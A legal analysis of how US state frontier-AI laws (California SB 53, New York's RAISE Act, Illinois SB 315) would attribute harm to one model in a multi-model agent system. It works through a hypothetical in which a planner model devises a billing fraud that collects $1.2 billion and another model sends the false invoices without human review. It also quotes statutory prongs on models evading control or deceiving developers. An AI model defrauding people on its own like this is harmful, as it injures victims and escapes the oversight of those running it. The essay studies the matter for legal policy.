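# Attributing autonomous harmful conduct to one AI model when several were involved

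## The legal question and the systems it concerns

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed with close copies. All three define catastrophic risk partly by what "a frontier model" does without meaningful human oversight, such as a cyberattack or a very large theft. That wording is easy to apply when one company's model does everything. But many AI systems combine several models, often from different companies, and some run on models that an outsider has modified. After a disaster involving such a system, someone has to work out which model, and therefore which company, the law should connect to the harm. This task, called attribution, depends on both what the statutes mean and what the surviving records can prove.

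### Models, agents and the software around them

An AI model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are roughly what the developer wants. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, in as many copies as the hardware allows. Two programs that behave quite differently may therefore be running the same model with different instructions, which makes identifying the model harder than identifying the program.

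A model only produces output. Other software, called the scaffold, has to read that output and act on it before an email is sent or money moves. The scaffold passes the model its instructions, stores notes between steps, provides tools such as a browser or a payment system, and carries out the tool calls that the model writes. A model set up this way to pursue a task over many steps is an agent. The operator is the person or company running the agent, and may not have developed any of the models inside it.

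Suppose an operator sets up a system to earn revenue. Model A plans, Model B carries out the plans, and a small Model C routes messages between them. The scaffold gives A the state of the accounts, and A writes an instruction, which C forwards to B. B drafts an invoice and a call to the email tool. The scaffold then sends the email and feeds any reply back in. Over some months the system collects $1.2 billion for goods that are never delivered, and no employee reads the invoices before they are sent. A and B were trained by different companies, and both are large enough to be frontier models. C is far too small to be one. Each part of this imaginary system is ordinary engineering.

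A careful operator keeps a trace, which is a time-ordered record of a run's prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. The trace may also include a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that some models write before an answer or action. None of the three state laws requires an operator to keep a trace.

People other than the original developer can also modify and run some models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset, which changes its weights and produces a derivative of the original. Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send inputs over the internet, so the developers can see the traffic. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights instead, so anyone can download the model, fine-tune it and run it on a machine the developer never sees.

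### The text of SB 53

The definitions in SB 53 build on one another. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, provides the text. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computer chips perform. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

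A company's legal status therefore depends on the models it has trained. The operator in the invoice example is not a frontier developer, whatever its system does, and neither is the company that made Model C. Few companies qualify at present. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported that only a handful of models were above the threshold and that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, systems containing two or more frontier models will become much more common.

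"Catastrophic risk" has several conditions packed into one sentence. The risk must be both foreseeable and material. It must also be a risk that something a frontier developer does with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will "materially contribute" to harm on a certain scale: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from a single incident. And the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

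- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its frontier developer or user.

The middle item is the autonomous-conduct prong (lawyers call each branch of a definition a "prong"). Its reference to theft expressly includes theft by false pretense, the crime the invoice example most resembles.

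The conditions are cumulative, which summaries sometimes miss. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, lists the casualty and damage figures beside the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough. Under the statute, an autonomous theft of $900 million would not be enough. Even the $1.2 billion in the invoice example might not qualify, because the statute doesn't define "incident" and the operator could argue that each of the thousands of invoices was a separate one. A continuous scheme should probably count as one incident, but the text doesn't settle it. A fall in the victims' share prices would not count towards the threshold, since SB 53 excludes lost equity value.

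The event that a developer must report is a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

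Nobody is hurt in the invoice example, so the most direct ground for a report is that a catastrophic risk materialised. The scheme would then have to meet the whole definition above, including foreseeability. If nobody could have foreseen it, the developers could argue that there was no catastrophic risk to materialise.

SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers repeat these definitions with two substantive changes. They replace "frontier model" with "foundation model", and they count an incident involving a model's weights if it results in property damage or loss, even if nobody is hurt. An employee of a frontier developer who warns about a smaller foundation model can therefore be protected, even though harm from that model would not trigger a mandatory incident report.

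### Three links between a developer and a harm

The words that connect a company to a harm vary across SB 53, and the variation matters once several models are involved.

Under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the death, injury or loss. Grammatically, the contributor is the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute", but in ordinary usage a material contributor need not be the sole or main cause.

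The same definition later requires an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things. Because it says "a frontier model" rather than "that model," the wording does not require this to be the model the developer deployed. On a literal reading, the developer of Model A could fall within the definition if its deployment of A contributed to a theft that Model B committed. A court might well prefer a narrower reading, in which the two models must be the same. That reading fits other parts of the act, which deal with catastrophic risk from a developer's own models, but the literal reading remains available.

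The reporting duty uses a looser word, requiring a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of ...". An event can be a critical safety incident whichever frontier developer's model was involved, so the word "pertaining" determines who has to report it. SB 53 does not define this word either, and in ordinary English an incident can pertain to a model that contributed very little.

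These provisions do not limit the result to one model. The reporting duty expressly covers more than one. "A frontier model" does not mean "exactly one frontier model", and California's codes have a general rule that the singular includes the plural. "Single" describes the incident, not the number of models. Even the exclusion for harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software applies only where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. On the face of the text, then, the invoice scheme could be one critical safety incident that both A's developer and B's developer have to report.

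The text requires at least one frontier model to have committed a listed act. If model A only planned a theft and model B only sent what it was told to send, both developers can say that their model never committed theft. The plural wording does not defeat that argument, because it lets two models qualify but does not combine half of the conduct by each into one theft.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

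An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than material contribution in California's SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer. The amending bill, in the text published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that follows California's definitions almost word for word. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also finds the same definition of catastrophic risk in both laws.

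Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also keeps the definition and the duty to report incidents pertaining to one or more of the developer's models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one "core regulatory template", to which Illinois adds a mandatory independent audit. An interpretation of the autonomous-conduct prong in one state will therefore be an obvious argument in the other two, although it will not bind their courts.

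| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
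| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

California's date comes from the state's default rule for new statutes because SB 53 sets no general start date. The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. For Illinois, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the effective date and a signing date of July 7. Crowell & Moring gives July 6 for the signing, but the difference does not matter here.

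Federal law could displace all of this through preemption, the doctrine that a valid federal rule overrides conflicting state law. SB 53 itself does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Congress has not yet passed such a rule. On December 2, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

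The executive branch has tried other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes two efforts. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a policy statement under which state laws that conflict with a federal regulatory scheme are impliedly preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, disputes that the president or the commission has the power to preempt state laws. As of the end of November, the article treated it as uncertain whether either effort would produce a court ruling before Congress legislates.

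Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the areas in which attribution has consequences under the state laws. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would replace the bar with a minimum standard and let more protective state laws survive, but the full text had not come out by the end of the month.

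Federal legislation might have the same attribution problem. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) covered an earlier draft from the same two sponsors. The draft combined a three-year freeze on state regulation of AI development with a definition of catastrophic risk much like California's. That definition used the same casualty and damage figures and included harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight.

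### What attribution triggers

Attribution matters to developers even before any harm occurs. A large frontier developer in California must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk, including risk from its internal use of its models. It must summarise its assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any internal-use assessment every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. To do this work, the developer has to form a view on attribution in advance. If A's developer believes that a theft carried out through someone else's Model B would never count as A's conduct, it may leave that scenario out of its assessment.

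The states' deadlines for reporting an incident start at different points, which matters in uncertain cases. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a developer could argue that it has discovered nothing until it knows that its model was involved. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72-hour deadline. The developers of A and B might both form that belief within a day of seeing the trace, long before anyone has worked out which model did what. All three laws allow developers to amend their reports later.

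Each state's reporting form need only cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. No field is required for other companies' models or for how the developer established its own model's role, though a developer could hardly explain why the incident qualifies without saying something about how it established that role.

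The civil penalties apply to large frontier developers, and only the state attorney general can seek them. They cover failing to publish or transmit a required document, failing to report an incident, departing from one's own framework, and making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The last could apply to a company that publicly denies its model's part in a disaster, unless the denial was reasonable and made in good faith. Illinois adds failure to obtain the audit. These penalties don't cover causing the catastrophe in any of the three states. If B's developer assessed the risk honestly, followed its framework and reported on time, it would owe no penalty for the $1.2 billion. If it failed to report, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million.

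Compensation for victims is a separate matter. New York and Illinois both state that their acts create no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue for a breach of either act. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under the act. All three statutes leave duties and remedies under other law intact, so the defrauded companies would sue in tort or contract, or for fraud, and would have to meet the tests of causation and fault that apply to those claims. A finding that an incident "pertained to" Model B would not establish that B's developer owes them money. Only New York's act has a clause preserving a large frontier developer's freedom to assert that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. A's developer and B's developer could each invoke that clause against the other.

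How officials read the autonomous-conduct prong in practice is unclear. New York and Illinois had not enforced it by early December 2026 because their laws were not yet in effect. In California, a court could interpret it if the Attorney General sued over an unreported incident or an employee sued for retaliation. The Office of Emergency Services could also apply it privately when considering whether a reported incident qualifies. Those reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the duty to publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary begins only on January 1, 2027. The lack of a public interpretation is therefore weak evidence that no regulator has had to interpret the prong.

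### What an attribution has to establish

Saying that a particular model met the autonomous-conduct prong involves several claims, and evidence for one may not help establish the others. One claim is about which weights produced the output at each step, and whether they were the developer's original or a derivative. In the invoice example, good server logs might settle this quickly, but they would not settle whether B "engaged in" the theft when it sent invoices that A had devised, because that depends as much on the meaning of the statute as on the facts.

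Oversight can also differ between components. The operator's staff might have approved A's weekly plans in outline but never looked at an invoice.

The last question, about mental state, arises from the comparison with a human. Theft by false pretense requires a person to make a knowingly false statement with intent to defraud, and murder generally requires malice. SB 53 covers conduct that would be one of these crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human", but it doesn't specify what that human knows or intends. A reader could assume a human with a guilty mind and look only at the outward conduct, or could look for something in B that corresponds to knowing the invoices were false. On the second reading, the evidence of intent that a prosecutor usually needs would have to come from a trace and perhaps a chain of thought. This difficulty may not arise for cyberattacks, because the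 statute lists them without reference to any human crime, though it doesn't define "cyberattack".

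## Which component of an agent system engages in conduct

In a system of several models, one model may have the criminal idea while another takes the only action the victim sees. The autonomous-conduct prong does not specify which of them engages in the conduct. The invoice example separates these roles, but it needs a fuller description before it can be used as a test.

### The invoice example

An operator runs a wholesale business and gives an agent system one instruction, to maximise collected receivables, meaning customer debts that are actually paid. Developer 1's Model A can read the accounts and the delivery records. A plans to bill existing customers for goods the business never shipped. It writes a list of customers, amounts and order numbers, with no hint that the orders are fictitious. Model C passes the list to Developer 2's Model B, which cannot see the delivery records. B writes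 the invoices and a call to the email tool for each one. The operator never asked for fraud, and no human reviewed A's plan.

A's inputs and outputs include the fact that the goods never shipped, while B's describe the orders as real. That is all we mean here by saying that A knows the invoices are false and B believes they are true.

The division of labour is fairly ordinary. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on identifying AI agents, describes a common pattern in which an agent splits its main goal into subgoals and delegates some of them to subagents, which then plan and act for themselves. Engineers call the managing model, here A, an orchestrator. The article quotes the developer of Kimi K2.5 as claiming that the model can direct up to 100 subagents on a complex task. It also asserts, without giving figures, that most software engineers let such a system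 finish in its own way and intervene only if they dislike the result. If so, the lack of review in the invoice example is ordinary too.

There is less evidence about systems that mix models from different developers. Arbel and colleagues note that Amazon's Alexa assistant runs on a custom version of Anthropic's Claude, which shows that one company's product can depend on another's model. Their example of a system that mixes models freely is fictional. A request to speed up a home network in 2030 leads a Claude agent to make seventeen copies of itself, consult a GPT-based service and send out small, cheap open-source Qwen models. The system ends up on a defence contractor's network, and nobody can establish which model approved that. The costs at least make this scenario plausible, since an operator has little reason to pay for a frontier model to forward messages. An operator might also add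 a model to check drafts before they are sent. The invoice example has no checker, but one that approved the invoices would raise much the same questions as B.

### Four candidates for the actor

There are four plausible answers to the question of what engaged in the conduct:

- the model that emits the last tool call before the harm, which is B;
- the model that forms the plan, which is A;
- every model whose output is part of the conduct, which means A, B and C;
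- the whole system, including the scaffold.

SB 53's comparison with a human doesn't settle which component engaged in the conduct, because the act doesn't specify how much of the system the human replaces. If a human clerk replaces B, he sends invoices he believes are genuine, which is not theft. If a human replaces A, that person uses software to collect money by lying, which is theft. If humans replace both models, only the planner is guilty. If one person replaces the entire system, that person bills for goods they know never shipped.

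All of these verdicts assume that the comparison includes what the actor knows. If it covers only outward conduct, the clerk's ignorance makes no difference.

### The model that emits the last tool call

The argument for B is short:

1. Theft by false pretense requires a false statement that reaches the victim.
2. No customer receives any statement until the scaffold sends an invoice.
3. B's tool call is the output that makes the scaffold send it.
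4. So B is the model that engages in the conduct.

On this view, A's plan is like a fraud that someone has only thought about. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, offers some support. It defines an "act" as a bodily movement, according to Open Casebook's *MPC Excerpts*. A model has no body, and a tool call is probably its nearest equivalent to a movement. The test is also easy to apply, because a decent trace shows which model emitted which call, whereas a plan may be scattered over thousands of messages.

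However, an engineer can change the answer by rearranging the software. Suppose the operator moves C to the end of the chain, so that B drafts each invoice and C converts the draft into a tool call. The customers receive the same invoices and lose the same money, but the prong no longer applies because C is now the actor and is not a frontier model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and leaves that problem to future legislation. That doesn't mean the legislature wanted a frontier model to fall outside the definition whenever a smaller one makes the tool call. An operator could build the system this way without a bad motive, since formatting tool calls is a typical job for a cheap model.

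### The model that forms the plan

The argument for A is that the choice to bill for undelivered goods, which makes the invoices fraudulent, appears only in A's output. B would have sent genuine invoices in the same way, so nothing B does is specific to theft. A carries out the choice by instructing B, which has no reason to doubt the instruction. If the acts of an unwitting helper count as the acts of whoever set the helper to work, then A committed the theft.

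The argument depends on that last premise. Criminal law has a version of it for humans, the doctrine of the innocent agent. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for legal practitioners, illustrates the doctrine with an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a vial of poison and asked her to give it to the baby as medicine. The nurse didn't, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's, and she was guilty of murder.

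The doctrine also covers fraud. In another of the guide's examples, someone posts a fraudulent order for goods and sends an unwitting person to collect them. The sender's deceit and the collector's act together form one offence, committed by the sender. In the invoice example, the helper also passes on the false statement. A Canadian case is closer to this. Law Times' *Jury permitted to rely on doctrine of innocent agent to convict accused* reports on a doctor's employee in Ontario who created false oxycodone prescriptions, which her brother or his accomplices took to pharmacies. She appealed her convictions for uttering forged documents and trafficking, and lost.

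California accepts the doctrine too. The California Supreme Court's *People v. McCoy* (2001) discusses a 1977 appeal by a woman who, while struggling with a man over her gun, called on her sister to shoot him. The sister did so and was acquitted, but the woman's murder conviction stood because she had used her sister as an innocent agent.

B fits the usual description of an innocent agent. Kentucky's statute, in FindLaw's *Liability for conduct of innocent or irresponsible person*, includes anyone who is not guilty because they were unaware of the criminal nature of the conduct. The doctrine would make A more than an accessory. Glanville Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, argued that the instigator is the perpetrator and cannot be an accessory to the agent's act, since that act is no crime. *Accomplices, Principals and Causation* (Melbourne University Law Review, 1980) also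 treats the instigator as a principal offender. The doctrine's theoretical basis is less settled than its results, and Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, disputed Williams's account of that basis.

So a human who did what A did would be guilty of theft. Developer 1 still has a good reply based on the wording of the codes. Kentucky's statute applies to a person who causes an innocent person "to engage in conduct constituting the offense". The Marshall Islands code, in *Liability for Conduct of Another; Complicity*, similarly makes the instigator "legally accountable" for the innocent person's conduct. Under both, the innocent person engages in the conduct and the instigator is accountable for it. SB 53 uses the phrase "engaging in conduct" but has no clause that makes one model accountable for what another does. Read strictly, the doctrine therefore supports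 treating B as the actor.

I don't think this reply is decisive, because A's instructions are also conduct, and a human who gave them to an unwitting clerk would have committed theft once the customers paid. But a court would have to be willing to describe A's conduct by its consequences.

#### Where the analogy fails

The doctrine sorts people into the guilty and the innocent. The commentary to *Guilt Established by Causing or Aiding Innocent Party in Commission of Crime*, a section of Guam's code, notes that California's Penal Code expressly lists groups such as children under 14 and people acting under duress. The doctrine isn't needed when a person uses a gun or a spreadsheet, because the act is that person's own. Treating B as a tool in that sense would seem to make it even easier to attribute the conduct to A, but A is software too, and the same reasoning would make both models tools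 of the operator. SB 53 rules out that conclusion by assuming that a frontier model can engage in conduct, but it gives no reason to treat A as an actor and B as a tool when both are frontier models.

Causation also works differently when the one following instructions is a model rather than a human clerk. The Australian Attorney-General's Department explains that procuring someone's conduct means intentionally bringing it about. A's message helps to bring about B's tool calls, but so do Developer 2's training, which made B follow instructions, and the operator's set-up, which told B to take instructions from A. A clerk's general willingness to obey is part of the clerk's own character and choices, whereas Developer 2 and the operator arranged B's, so it is hard to say why A's message should be treated as the only cause.

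Innocent agency also serves a different purpose from SB 53. It lets a court convict the instigator without convicting the dupe, which is fair to someone like the nurse's child. SB 53 doesn't punish models, and a finding that B is innocent mainly helps Developer 2, which may then have nothing to report. Yet a regulator might badly want to know that B will send thousands of invoices without checking whether anyone delivered the goods. Fairness to the dupe is therefore a rather weak reason to excuse a company from filing a report.

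Finally, A and B might be two copies of the same model with different instructions. SB 53 defines a frontier model by how its developer trained it, so the copies would presumably be one frontier model, and "A acts through B" would mean that a model acts through itself. The developer would then be easy to identify, but it would still be unclear whether the model committed theft, since one copy had the delivery records and the other sent the invoices. Arbel and colleagues point out more generally that SB 53 doesn't specify how to attribute a model's evasion of control when the system spans many instances, spawns subagents or shares weights with other deployments.

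### Every model whose output is part of the conduct

Developers 1 and 2 can each argue that their own model did only half of a theft. Human law answers this argument in *McCoy*, a California Supreme Court case about two men who fired from a car at a group in Stockton in 1995. McCoy's bullets killed one of the group, and his passenger, Lakey, also fired. McCoy claimed that he had believed he was about to be shot, which could have reduced his crime to manslaughter. The court unanimously held that Lakey could still be guilty of murder, because each participant's guilt depends on the combined acts of everyone involved and on that participant's own mental state. The court gave the example of one person who restrains a victim while another stabs the victim. Both are direct perpetrators, and nobody has to decide which of them was the main one.

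On this argument, every model whose output made up part of the invoice theft engaged in the conduct. The Model Penal Code's definition expressly allows conduct to consist of several acts "where relevant", and this theft did: choosing the false claims, putting them into invoices and sending them. No model performed all of these acts, but if a human can engage in a theft by performing some of the acts while others perform the rest, a model can too. This reading also fits a statute whose reporting duty covers incidents pertaining to "one or more" of a developer's models.

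It lacks an obvious stopping point. C's output was part of the series because C forwarded A's list, but so was the output of any model that translated an invoice into Spanish or filled in a postal address. C is too small to fall under the statute, and SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. But size would not exclude a frontier model that did the translating.

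Human law avoids the problem by making liability depend on what each participant knew and wanted. Under *McCoy*, someone who assists in a crime like this one must know the perpetrator's criminal purpose and intend to further it, so a translator who suspects nothing is not guilty of theft. Adding that condition would keep the reading from covering every model that handled an invoice, but the boundary would then depend on evidence about each model's mental state, which may be hard to get. The reading with the condition still seems better to me. It treats A as having committed what would be theft, and B as having taken part in the conduct without doing so. The words "materially contribute" raise a separate question about how much a model must contribute to the loss.

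### The whole system

This view has more support in the statutory text than one might expect:

1. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based "system" that can infer, from its input, how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments.
2. The invoice system does this. It takes in an instruction to collect money and puts out emails that get customers to pay.
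3. Only the system as a whole has both the knowledge that the goods never shipped and the means to bill for them.
4. So the system is what engages in theft.

Arbel and colleagues give a deeper reason to consider units larger than a single model. They want the law to create incentives for AI agents themselves, which they argue works only if the law counts agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one alone deters neither, and the law should treat them as a single agent. A group of models that jointly pursues one set of goals might likewise be one agent, whoever trained the parts. But it isn't clear that the invoice system would pass this test. A's outputs are directed at collecting money by any available means,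 while B's are directed at issuing correct invoices, and B might well have stopped if it had seen the delivery records.

The definition of a frontier model counts against the whole-system view, because it covers only models that someone has trained. Developers 1 and 2 trained A and B, but nobody trained the system. SB 53 also has no rule for adding together the computing power used to train two models that an operator has connected. The California Legislature defined "deploy" to include making a frontier model available for "combination with other software", wording under which the model is one part of the combination.

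This view would also have an odd practical result. If the system is the actor and counts as a frontier model, it has no frontier developer, because the operator only assembled it. Possibly nobody would then have to report a $1.2 billion theft. The view works much better when one company builds the whole product from its own frontier models, because that company is the obvious one to answer for the system, but few people would dispute attribution in that case anyway.

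### Three variations

Small changes to the example show how much the candidates differ. The table lists what would have committed theft under each test, assuming the actor must know the invoices are false. It does not address whether the whole system could count as a frontier model.

| Test for the actor | Original example | B notices and continues | A suggests, B chooses | Fixed code sends the invoices |
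|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last tool call | Nothing, because B doesn't know | B | B | Nothing, or A if its output counts as the last call |
| Plan | A | A | B | A |
| Every model taking part | A | A and B | B, and possibly A | A |
| Whole system | The system | The system | The system | The system |

In the first variation, B receives a customer's complaint that nothing arrived, writes that the orders appear to be fictitious, and keeps sending invoices. B now has the knowledge and also makes the tool call, so there is a theft under the last-call test, where before there was none. A is no less responsible than before. *McCoy* applies the same principle whether the person who acts is innocent, less culpable than the instigator or more culpable, and the Australian guide states that a court need not find the agent innocent. On the reading that includes every participant, both developers now have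 a model that committed a theft.

In the second variation, A lists ten ways to raise collections. One is to bill for undelivered goods, which A describes as fraudulent and does not recommend. B picks it anyway and writes the invoices. The plan test now points to B, if forming a plan means adopting it rather than just thinking of it. It is harder to say whether A took part. The Australian guide distinguishes a passenger who openly plies a driver with drink, and so abets drunk driving, from one who secretly spikes the driver's drink, and so procures the offence. A's list is not much like either case, because A offered the idea with a warning.

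But a suggestion can sometimes be enough. In *McCoy* the court imagined Iago falsely telling Othello that his wife was unfaithful, hoping Othello would kill her. Although Othello makes the decision, Iago is guilty of murder if he acted with malice. If A had praised the fraudulent option and hidden the risks, its role would have been much closer to Iago's.

The third variation removes B. A produces a spreadsheet of customers and amounts, and ordinary code written by the operator's engineers merges it with a template and emails the results every night. The last-call test is hard to apply here, because no model calls the email tool. Treating A's spreadsheet as the last call would mean accepting that what matters is the output that led to the harm, however many steps followed. The plan test becomes simpler, because A no longer acts through an innocent agent. A human who put false figures into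 an automatic mailing program would be a thief without any special doctrine, and it would be strange if Developer 1's position depended on whether the operator had sent the emails with a script or with Model B.

If only outward conduct counts under SB 53, the result in the original example changes. B would commit theft under the last-call test, and A and B would both commit theft under the test that includes every participant. Whether B noticed the fraud would no longer affect any verdict in the table.

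## Material contribution when several models take part

Even if Models A and B both took part in the invoice theft, each developer can argue that its model made no real difference to the loss. Developer 2 might argue that a competitor's model would have written the same invoices. Whether this argument works depends on what "materially contribute" means. The phrase is undefined, and it also appears in SB 53's exclusion for combined software.

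### The exclusion for combined software

In the text that AGORA reproduces, harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" is not a catastrophic risk if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". SB 1047, a safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, contained an earlier, longer version of this exclusion. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) excludes harm from a covered model (roughly, the bill's term for a frontier model) combined with "other software, including other models", unless the covered model materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause or enable the harm.

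Model B probably counts as "other software" when Developer 1 relies on the exclusion in SB 53, even though SB 53 omits SB 1047's phrase "including other models". People ordinarily call a model software, and the word "including" in SB 1047 treats models as one kind of software. The legislature could have dropped the phrase to limit the exclusion to conventional programs, but SB 53 is shorter than SB 1047 throughout, and cutting an example is a poor way to change a rule. In any case, little depends on the answer. If B is not "other software", Developer 1 loses the exclusion, but the main definition of catastrophic risk still requires its activity to contribute materially to the loss. If the exclusion does apply to A, it removes only A's part, and Developer 2 is still accountable for B.

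The other change in wording matters more, because under SB 53 a contribution to the harm is enough, whether or not A added to B's abilities. Under SB 1047, Developer 1 could have argued that A added nothing to B's ability, since B could write and send invoices before A gave it any instructions. The reply would be that B could not commit this particular fraud without a list of false orders. SB 1047 was broader in another respect. Unlike SB 53, it expressly covered conduct that would amount to soliciting or aiding a crime, which might have included A's instructions even if only B committed the theft.

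The exclusion also implies that a frontier model combined with other software can cause harm without "materially" contributing to it. Being one cause among many is therefore not enough, and the contribution must also be large enough. Applying this test requires deciding what counts as a cause and measuring how large a cause the model was.

### Tests of causation

Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Joseph Halpern (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. In the original invoice example, A, B and C all pass it. There would have been nothing to invoice without A's plan, B would not have received the list without C, and nobody would have paid without B's invoices.

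The but-for test fails when there is a backup. Suppose the operator has configured the scaffold to send planning tasks to a standby model, D, whenever A is unavailable, and D would have produced the same plan. The theft would have happened without A, so A is not a but-for cause. D never ran, so it isn't one either, and the theft appears to have no planner. Philosophers call this preemption. In Halpern's illustration, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. A related problem arises when lightning and an arsonist's match ignite a forest at the same time and either alone would have started the fire, so neither is a but-for cause.

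California courts usually apply the substantial-factor test in tort cases. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. This definition is close to the ordinary meaning of "materially contribute", and a California judge might well borrow it. But conduct is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Courts make an exception for independent causes that were each enough to produce the harm. D never acted, so it isn't obvious that the exception covers a standby.

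The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test for cases like these, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without it. Here, A's plan, C's forwarding, B's invoices and the customers' payments were together sufficient. Without A's plan, the other three would not have been, so A is a cause even with D on standby.

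Halpern objects that Wright never defines "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire's act a cause even though David killed her. Wright responds by adding the condition that Pamela must be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern doesn't think this helps, because Pamela dies whether or not that condition holds.

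Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to remove the vagueness by requiring an explicit model of the situation. It lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for how each one depends on the others. An event X is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables in which changing X changes the outcome. If X stays as it was, the outcome must still occur in that setting, even after returning any of the variables between X and the outcome to their actual values.
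3. X contains nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of the fire.

In the standby case, one variable represents whether A plans the theft and another whether D does. D plans it only if A doesn't, and the theft happens if either model plans it. In fact, A planned it and D did not. If we hold D's variable at "did not plan" and remove A's plan, the theft does not happen. A is therefore an actual cause, but D fails the first condition because it did not plan the theft.

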